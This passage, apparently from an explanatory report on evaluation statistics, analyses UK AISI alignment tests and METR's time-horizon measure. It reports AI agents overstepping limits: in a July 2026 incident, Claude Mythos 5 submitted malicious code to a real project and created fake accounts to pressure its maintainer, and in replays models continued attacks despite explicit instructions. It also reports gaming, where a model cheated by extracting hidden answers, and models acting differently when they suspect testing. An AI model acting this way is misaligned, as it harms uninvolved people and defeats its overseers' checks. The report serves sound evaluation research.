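The right value of n depends on the claim. For a claim about the average misconduct rate in the tested scenarios, n is the total number of attempts. For a claim about new scenarios of the same kind, the safe choice is the number of scenarios. Some situations may trigger misconduct every time, and an evaluator who hasn't included any of them won't find them by repeating the others.

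In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges in 100 scenarios and recorded whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the challenge. The measured rate was zero for GPT-5.5, with five attempts at each scenario, and for Claude Opus 5.5, with three.

| Result with no misconduct | Upper limit for the tested scenarios | Upper limit for similar new scenarios |
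|---|---|---|
| Invented: 25 scenarios, 5 attempts each | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5: 100 scenarios, 3 attempts each | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5: 100 scenarios, 5 attempts each | 0.7% | 3.6% |

The limits for the tested scenarios apply to the average misconduct rate across those scenarios. In any single scenario with five attempts and no detected misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 52%. All the limits also assume that the evaluator detects every case of misconduct. If a monitor catches only 80% of cases, the limits rise by about a quarter.

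Järviniemi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 in a replay of a real incident, where it often continued an attack on an uninvolved person. The 3.6% limit does not apply to the replay, which started with an attack already under way and so was a different kind of scenario from the original 100. In those 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier.

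UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It appropriately warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### One incident, replayed many times

The incident happened in July 2026 during one of UK AISI's own cybersecurity evaluations. The institute ran a single challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those attempts an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts and was responsible for nine of the 10, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake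 accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that case in simulation. They gave a model a summary of the agent's work up to the point where the agent was about to submit the code, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They added 0 to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Each of 10 models completed 225 replays, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

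Across all 2,250 replays, the models continued the attack 42% of the time. The margin of error from random variation between attempts is only about 2 percentage points, but the 42% is an average over the models and levels that the researchers chose. A different selection could produce a very different figure even if each model behaved the same way.

The results for a single model and level are easier to interpret. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The table compares these results with the model's behaviour in the original challenge and in the 100 simulated scenarios.

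| Test of Mythos 5 | Result | 95% interval | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge, any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | 10% to 36% | That challenge under the same conditions |
| Replay with 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% | That point in one incident |
| The same replay with an explicit instruction | 3 of 25 | 3% to 31% | The same point, with the instruction |
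| 100 simulated scenarios, five attempts each | 60% | 50% to 70% at the widest | Similar simulated scenarios |

The tests count different actions and start at different points, so no single row gives Mythos 5's general rate of misconduct. The replays start just before an attack that the model had already prepared, so their high rate is unsurprising and doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would get to that point.

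Replays are much better suited to measuring the effect of a change in one situation. The explicit instruction clearly reduced the attack rate, since the two intervals are far apart. The 16 clarifications had no visible effect, even though, when the researchers asked it separately, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. An evaluator would have to repeat the comparison in other incidents to learn whether instructions work as well there.

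The 100 scenarios support broader comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 32%, and its 28-point difference from Mythos 5 would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if every scenario had either always or never triggered an attack. The difference between Claude Opus 4.8 at 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7% is not statistically significant. All the scenarios came from one automated process and concerned cybersecurity challenges, so even the clear differences may not hold for other kinds of work.

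The measured rates may also be biased. Opus 4.8 reached its text length limit in 153 of 200 attempts, which may have cut off some attacks. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of attempts that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real challenge. Newer Claude models had much lower misconduct rates than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the decline.

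### When one case is enough

Some important claims don't need a rate. One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. The three replays in which Mythos 5 attacked despite an explicit instruction prove that such an instruction doesn't reliably stop it in that situation. No number of attempts without an attack could prove that it does.

A single case can also justify action. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring since July. The institute had good reason to start before it knew how often such incidents happen, because one successful attack on a real person could cause serious harm.

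The strength of this kind of evidence depends on the case. The July incident is strong evidence because the agent's actions affected real people outside the test. Hoang's chess experiment is weaker evidence of cheating, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably have treated the engine as part of its ability.

Evidence that misconduct has occurred can't show which of two models is safer or whether a new model has improved. Dividing known incidents by records searched doesn't solve this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is fewer than one in 100 million, compared with nine in 43 for Mythos 5 in UK AISI's challenge. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach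 an outside system, so the lower figure is weak evidence of what a model does when it has one.

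## METR's time horizon: how the interval accounts for tasks

Readers of most agent scores have to work out whether the published interval accounts for the choice of tasks. METR publishes the method, code and raw data behind its best-known measure, the time horizon, and its intervals do account for that choice. They are very wide. In March 2026, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

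A time horizon measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

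The time horizon puts very different models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). No single pass rate could compare them, because GPT-2 would score zero on any benchmark hard enough for o3.

### From human times to a curve

In January 2026, METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that mostly take between a minute and several hours. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

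METR pays professionals to do the tasks under timed conditions, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This average suits times that differ by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. The calculation then treats every task's time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for errors in the human times widens the intervals by 14%.

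The agent typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets the success threshold at the human level. For RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating and rescore them where necessary.

METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time t:

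**probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))**

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own h and β. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

**odds of success = (h / t)^β**

When a task takes exactly h, the odds are 1 and the probability is 50%. The best-fitting h and β are those that maximise

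**Σ w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]**

where S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, p is the curve's prediction and w is the task's weight. This sum is highest when the predictions are close to the observed rates, and it falls sharply when the curve predicts near-certain success on a task that the agent fails. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fits more flexible curves to the same 228 tasks, but the logistic curve is METR's standard.

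### The 50% and 80% horizons

At 80% success the odds are 4, so the 80% horizon is the value of t that makes (h/t)^β equal to 4:

**80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two values imply a slope of about 0.6, since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, and 719 × 0.099 is 71 minutes. The same slope gives a prediction for any task length:

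| Time a human expert takes | Predicted success for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Opus 4.6's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six for earlier models.

A gentle slope makes the horizon very sensitive to errors in the success rates. Suppose the suite's long tasks happen to suit Opus 4.6, so that it succeeds on 60% of attempts at 12-hour tasks instead of 50%. If the slope stays the same, the estimated horizon doubles to about 24 hours. With the steeper slopes of the earlier models, the same increase of 10 percentage points would multiply the horizon by only 1.5 to 1.7.

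An error of 10 points is ordinary for an agent benchmark. Expressed as a time horizon, the same error is a factor of about two in either direction. METR says the choice of tasks often changes its results by that much.

### Families of related tasks

Tasks in the same family are similar, so an agent that can do one can often do the rest. A family in METR's suite has 1 to 20 tasks. If every task had equal weight, a family of 20 would influence the curve as much as 20 unrelated tasks, although it provides much less information.

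METR therefore gives each task a weight of

**w = 1 / √(number of tasks in its family)**

In a family of 20, each task has a weight of 0.22, for a total of 4.5. The total would be 20 if the tasks were treated as unrelated and 1 if they were treated as copies of one task. A weight of 4.5 is appropriate if the tasks' results have a correlation of about 0.18, because under the clustering formula applied to AA-Briefcase's four scenarios, they then carry as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.18), or about 4.5, independent tasks. If the true correlation is higher, large families still have too much influence.

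The weights only affect the estimate. To make the interval reflect the resemblance within families as well, METR has to redraw whole families.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR's method is a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
2. Within each drawn family, draw the same number of tasks that it had, again allowing repeats.
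3. For each drawn task, draw the same number of attempts from those on record.
4. Recompute the weights, fit a new curve and note its horizon.
5. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the resampling 10,000 times. Each time, about 37% of the families don't appear and others appear two or three times. The resulting spread of horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which families the suite happens to contain.

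A toy suite of three families with two tasks each shows why this matters. Every task takes a human four hours, and the agent attempts each one eight times.

| Family | First task | Second task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Data processing | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 50% |
| Security | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 12.5% |

The agent succeeds on 24 of its 48 attempts, so its 50% horizon is four hours. Tasks of a single length can't reveal a slope, so assume that it is 0.6, as for Opus 4.6. The 95% range depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

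| What the bootstrap redraws | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | 40% to 60% | 2 to 8 hours |
| Tasks, ignoring families, then attempts | 21% to 79% | 26 minutes to 37 hours |
| Families, then tasks, then attempts | 12.5% to 87.5% | 9 minutes to 102 hours |

When the bootstrap redraws only attempts, every repetition contains all three families, so the agent's strength at debugging always offsets its weakness at security and the average stays near 50%. When the bootstrap redraws families, one repetition in 27 contains only security tasks and another one in 27 contains only debugging tasks. These repetitions correspond to suites that someone else might have built. Redrawing families gives a very wide range because three families are far too few to give a precise estimate, but that range is the appropriate one for a claim about four-hour tasks in general.

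### Why more attempts would hardly help

GPT-5 shows the same pattern in milder form on METR's own suite. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on every mixed task, the between-task variance B would be about 0.167 and the within-task variance W about 0.083. The intraclass correlation is therefore about two thirds or higher, similar to the values for other agents.

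Going from the eight attempts at each task that Kwa and colleagues used to unlimited attempts would therefore narrow an interval over tasks by only about 3%. METR's results page describes six attempts at each task, which widens such an interval by only about 1% compared with eight.

METR's interval may be slightly too wide for the error it is meant to cover. The observed success rate on a task already contains some attempt noise, so a bootstrap that redraws the tasks but keeps their attempts unchanged includes that noise once. Redrawing the attempts as well includes it twice, which adds 2% or 3% to the width with GPT-5's figures. Redrawing tasks within families has a similar effect, which could be larger for families with several dissimilar tasks. Both effects are small compared with a factor of two.

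### The published intervals

In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's David Rein discusses what this estimate means in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

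| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The intervals are lopsided partly because they are given in hours. If the horizon could be half or double an estimate of 12 hours, the interval runs from 6 to 24 hours, which is 6 hours below the estimate and 12 hours above it. But the last two columns compare ratios, and the upper side is still longer for all three models.

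The reason is a shortage of long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counts only 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take a human more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. None of the suite's 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

METR's task suite can only just distinguish a true horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 from one of 66 hours, which is about where the published interval ends. At a slope of 0.6, the two horizons imply very similar success rates on short tasks, so mainly long tasks can separate them. The predicted rates are 56% and 78% on an 8-hour task and 37% and 62% on a 30-hour task, a gap of 22 to 25 points. With 19 long tasks, the margin of error is about 19 points if results vary between tasks as much as GPT-5's did.

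The tasks constrain the lower end of the interval better than the upper end. An agent with a horizon of 5 hours instead of 12 would also fail more of the tasks that take one to eight hours, and the suite has more of those than of longer tasks. If a redrawn suite happens to contain long tasks that the agent fails, the agent's good results on medium tasks keep the estimate from dropping very far. But if the agent solves the long tasks in the redrawn suite, the suite lacks the longer tasks needed to show where success falls to 50%, so the fitted curve can cross that level well beyond 30 hours.

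The upper ends for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both extrapolations of this kind, not measured limits. Mythos Preview has the higher estimate, but its interval ends at 55 hours, while Opus 4.6's ends at 66. That makes sense if Mythos Preview's success rate falls more steeply with task length, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 is more likely to complete 60-hour tasks.

A few tasks can also move the estimate itself. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. The lower figure is still inside the interval, as it should be if the interval accounts for the choice of tasks.

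### Why the trend is more certain than any one horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This margin of about 19% is far narrower than the margin on any recent model's horizon.

One reason is that all the models are tested on the same tasks. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model that can attempt them gets a longer horizon. An error that doubled all the horizons would move the whole trend line up without changing the doubling time, much as a paired comparison of two agents cancels the difficulty of the tasks they share.

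METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't include the correlation between models' estimates that a paired comparison needs. Anyone could calculate a paired interval from the raw data by applying each resampled set of tasks to both models and taking the ratio of their horizons.

The cancellation is incomplete when an error affects only part of the range. GPT-2 fails long tasks whether they are unusually easy or unusually hard, so an unrepresentative selection of long tasks shifts only the newest models' time horizons and can change the slope of the trend line. Recent growth is therefore less certain than growth since 2019.

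### From 170 tasks to 228

The suite that Kwa and colleagues used had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST and a few other sources, 7 from RE-Bench, and the 66 single-step tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of them took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the new models. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, with the 228 tasks. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* notes that this version added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones.

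The two totals understate the change, because the single steps have almost no influence on the results for current models. The number of other tasks grew from 104 to 162. If the added tasks were independent of the old ones and similar in difficulty, the interval for a typical model would be about 20% narrower, since √(104/162) is 0.80.

The models improved faster than that. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice the horizon, so its 50% point fell in the sparse part of the new suite. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, slightly more than the factor of 11 for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. METR's February report already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

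The same commentary puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Since the new tasks are mostly relevant to recent models, revising the suite can change the estimate of recent growth even if no model has changed.

### Measurements above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human that long. The notice was still on the page in August.

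Five tasks are too few to establish a horizon of 16 hours without relying on the curve. If an agent solved all five, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would start at 48%, slightly below half. Six such tasks would be the minimum, and the agent would have to solve all six.

The same shortage of tasks affects the bootstrap. If each of the five tasks is its own family, the middle 95% of redrawn suites contain between one and ten tasks of this length. If an agent solved every task in the suite on every attempt, the curve would never fall to 50%, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite and only the lower end of an interval would be meaningful.

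METR therefore reported a lower bound for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours." Sixteen hours is the point where METR no longer trusts its estimate. It is easy to confuse with the bottom of the confidence interval, which is 8.5 hours. The data support, with 97.5% confidence, a horizon above 8.5 hours on tasks like these.

That is enough for some decisions. If a safety policy called for stronger safeguards once a model's horizon passed four hours, this result would be enough to require them. If the policy set the threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, the result would be inconclusive, because 40 lies inside the interval. The upper bound also gives no assurance that the model is below any higher threshold, because that bound depends on the shape of the curve beyond the longest task.

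Lower bounds are also a poor basis for rankings and trends. Two models with horizons of "at least 16 hours" could be equal or differ by a factor of five. If the true horizon is longer, fitting a trend as if 16 hours were a measurement would make progress look slower than it is. Statisticians call such a value censored, and they usually fit the trend using the probability that the horizon exceeds the bound.

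### Longer tasks and other measures

Adding more long tasks would be the most direct solution, but it would be expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

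The precision would be modest even then. Fifty tasks near a model's horizon give a margin of about 12 points on its success rate, if results vary between tasks as GPT-5's did. At a slope of 0.6, that margin translates to a factor of 2.2 in the horizon in either direction. A suite that measured horizons well up to 32 hours would also cover new models for only a few months if horizons keep doubling every four months.

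METR nevertheless extended the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the original ones. On tasks with automatically checkable results, progress is still exponential. The 16-hour limit applied to the 228-task suite, so it shouldn't be applied to results from the new one.

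Some of METR's recent findings, such as its comparison of Claude Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1, don't use a time scale. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers rate the designs. None was useful to the staff, Newsroom America reports, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

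Ratings like these can track progress on work that automatic tests can't check, and they have no 16-hour limit. But the steps on the rating scale may differ in size, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from the ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

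## METR's time horizon: what the interval leaves out and how it is read

METR's interval for a time horizon covers the error from the choice of test tasks. It leaves out possible error in the shape of the curve, the human time for each task and the scoring of each attempt. In a March 2026 note, METR varied several of these choices to see how much the results changed. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Few tasks in the suite were hard enough to constrain that model's curve, so its estimate depended more on assumptions than any other model's did.

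### A slope that was too shallow

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software mistakenly subtracted a penalty from the measure of fit that grew with the square of the slope. Such penalties, called regularization, keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the earlier estimates had been up to 25% too high.

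A small change in slope has this effect because most tasks in the suite are much shorter than a strong model's horizon. If the penalty reduced Opus 4.6's slope from 0.6 to 0.5 while the curve still predicted 66% success on four-hour tasks, the curve would fall more slowly beyond four hours and reach 50% at about 15 hours instead of 12. Below four hours it would underestimate success, and the 80% horizon would drop from 71 minutes to 56. Anything else that flattens a strong model's curve tends to lengthen its 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon.

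The logistic curve itself can cause such flattening. With a slope of 1, Opus 4.6's curve would predict only one failure in 720 attempts at a one-minute task. Models fail very easy tasks more often than that, and the fitting formula heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure adds a penalty of 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, compared with 0.9 if it predicted 60%. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallow, even if a steeper one would describe the long tasks better.

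METR demonstrated the problem by recalculating Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when performance improves, so part of the 12-hour estimate reflects the shape of the fitted curve rather than success on long tasks.

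METR then tried 11 alternative methods. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, several use other curves or measures of fit, and some follow the data without assuming a particular shape. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons.

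To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published estimate.

Fithian and Drew Nguyen improved on the shared slope by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's curve can't flatten over that range. For six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new curves changed the estimates substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

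The new curves predicted left-out families better on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, though for most individual models the improvement was within the noise. A bootstrap can't reveal this kind of misfit, because it fits the same unsuitable type of curve to every resampled suite.

### Errors in the human times

The March note also estimates how inexact the human times are, using tasks that several people completed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true time. Averaging reduces the error, so that with n successful attempts the typical error is a factor of

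**e^(0.78 / √n)**

which is 2.2 for one attempt and 1.5 for four. When METR has no valid human time, it relies on an expert's estimate, and the typical error is then a factor of 2.9. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%, and most of the longer tasks are among them.

These errors bias the horizon as well as making it less certain. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose times came out too high by chance. If a model solves a "16-hour" task that really takes 8 hours, the calculation counts that as a 16-hour success. The errors also mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve.

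Nobody can take the noise out of the human times, but METR could add more and watch what happened. The method, called SIMEX for "simulate and extrapolate", has four steps:

1. Multiply the human times by random errors. The level λ sets their variance relative to the error already in the data, so λ = 1 doubles the total.
2. Create 200 noisy datasets at each level and calculate the horizon for each.
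3. Fit a curve to the results: noisy horizon = original horizon × e^(bλ).
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the noise would be zero.

The corrected estimate is therefore

**original horizon × e^(−b)**

For Opus 4.6 it was 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. This implies that b is about 0.45, so doubling the noise raised the horizon by 56% on average.

The last step is the weak one because it assumes that removing noise has the opposite effect of adding it, and even the effect of adding it was unclear. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained gave a 95% range from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. Reversing that effect would reduce the horizon by 0% to 60%. METR suggests that accounting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% on average, but warns readers not to put much weight on these numbers.

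A simpler check was to cap every human task time at eight hours. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated task times can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

Correcting other errors raises the estimates. METR averages only successful human attempts, but someone giving up after six hours is also evidence that a task is long. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If that correction and the 36% reduction both applied to Opus 4.6 and could be multiplied together, its horizon would fall by only 6% to 18%. METR had grounds to exclude failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

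The horizons also depend on whose times METR measures. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR hired skilled professionals, but engineers at leading AI companies would probably be faster, and using their times would shorten the horizons.

Scoring can be just as important. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. On METR's standard scaffold, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Resampling tasks can't show whether such an attempt should count as a success, a failure or neither.

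### Which changes stay inside the interval

Opus 4.6's interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, starts at about 5 hours 18 minutes.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
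| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |
| Private tasks, the correction and other curves | 5 h 9 min to 5 h 36 min |

Each change made on its own leaves the estimate inside the interval. Some combinations of changes put it just below, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the interval and that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty.

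The estimates do stay inside the interval, but that is a weak test of whether a choice matters. The interval shows how far the estimate might move on other tasks, while most rows in the table use the same tasks and differ only in the analysis. Nearly all of METR's changes also lower the estimate. If the shared slope is the better method, the whole interval should move with the estimate. Moving it down by 30% would put the lower end at about 3.7 hours, which could matter to someone whose safety threshold is 4 hours.

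### Too few tasks in the decisive range

Outside critics have focused on the number of tasks. In a December 2025 online forum post, one critic counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, even though the best models' horizons had been in this range for most of that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can matter. It succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours.

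The author also pointed out that METR had published the topics of these tasks. A developer could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally, and a single extra success would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

METR largely accepts the point about sample size. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that the number of tasks had originally been adequate but was becoming a problem. In the comments on the post, a METR researcher defended the growth trend rather than the individual estimates, arguing that many different curves produce the same exponential growth.

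The post also suggested that the link between human time and success depended mainly on the suite's single-step tasks. A reader recalculated the relationship without those tasks and found almost the same slope, although human time then explained about half the variation in success, down from 83%. The author accepted the correction.

A second post, from April 2026, argued that the intervals were too wide to be useful and that METR's chart hid the problem by cutting off Opus 4.6's upper bound. The objection to the chart is fair, because readers need to see the upper end to tell how lopsided the interval is. A METR researcher replied that METR probably needed a better way to present the uncertainty, and that Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately measure.

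METR may consider the upper end of its own interval unlikely. When it published an interval reaching 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. The interval is based only on the tests, while METR's judgment also draws on its experience with the model and on other benchmarks.

The April critics asked why METR hadn't added more long tasks. METR's researcher answered that it had tried. A set of coding tasks it developed with Epoch AI was less representative than the existing ones, and models had partly mastered it before it was finished. The critics also withdrew a claim that METR never tested models in popular scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. METR had tested them and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

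### Several growth curves fit equally well

A different objection concerns forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data. One was the exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, two had a doubling time that gets shorter, and the last levelled off. All four predicted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

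A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only recent models and that the alternatives would probably fit less well with data going back to 2019. When Moss added the older models, the differences in predictive score shrank from at most about six points to about three, which did not settle the matter in METR's favour.

METR reports that an exponential trend fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. This rules out two extreme shapes, but not a doubling time that slowly shortens. Moss's objection is therefore strong against long forecasts but weak against the growth METR has already measured, because all four curves match for past dates.

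Kwa's note gives an example of how much the choice can matter. One forecasting model has a setting for how much easier each doubling is than the last. Changing this setting alone can move the model's forecast date for the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too high?

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too high, because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

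Because of this variation, an 80% horizon could mean either the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second value is lower, because at 80% success the hard tasks reduce the average more than the easy ones raise it. For the newest model in the data, Moss estimated about 110 minutes on the first meaning and 5 minutes on the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

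Moss assumed that METR's method described tasks of average difficulty. METR's researchers replied that they fit their curve to all tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so it comes closer to describing a random task. Moss agreed that the original description was wrong, which removes the stated reason for the factor of ten.

The variation in difficulty also explains only part of the gap between Moss's two estimates. For 80% of tasks of a given length to be within a model's reach, the model needs a margin of 0.84 standard deviations, which is a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, in task length. The gap is a factor of 22, so other parts of Moss's model must contribute. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss grouped measured human times with experts' rougher estimates,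 which makes difficulty look more variable than it is.

METR's 80% horizons deserve less trust than its 50% horizons. Kwa describes them as something of an afterthought. The same curve determines both figures, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and shorten a model's 80% horizon.

### When two models differ although their intervals overlap

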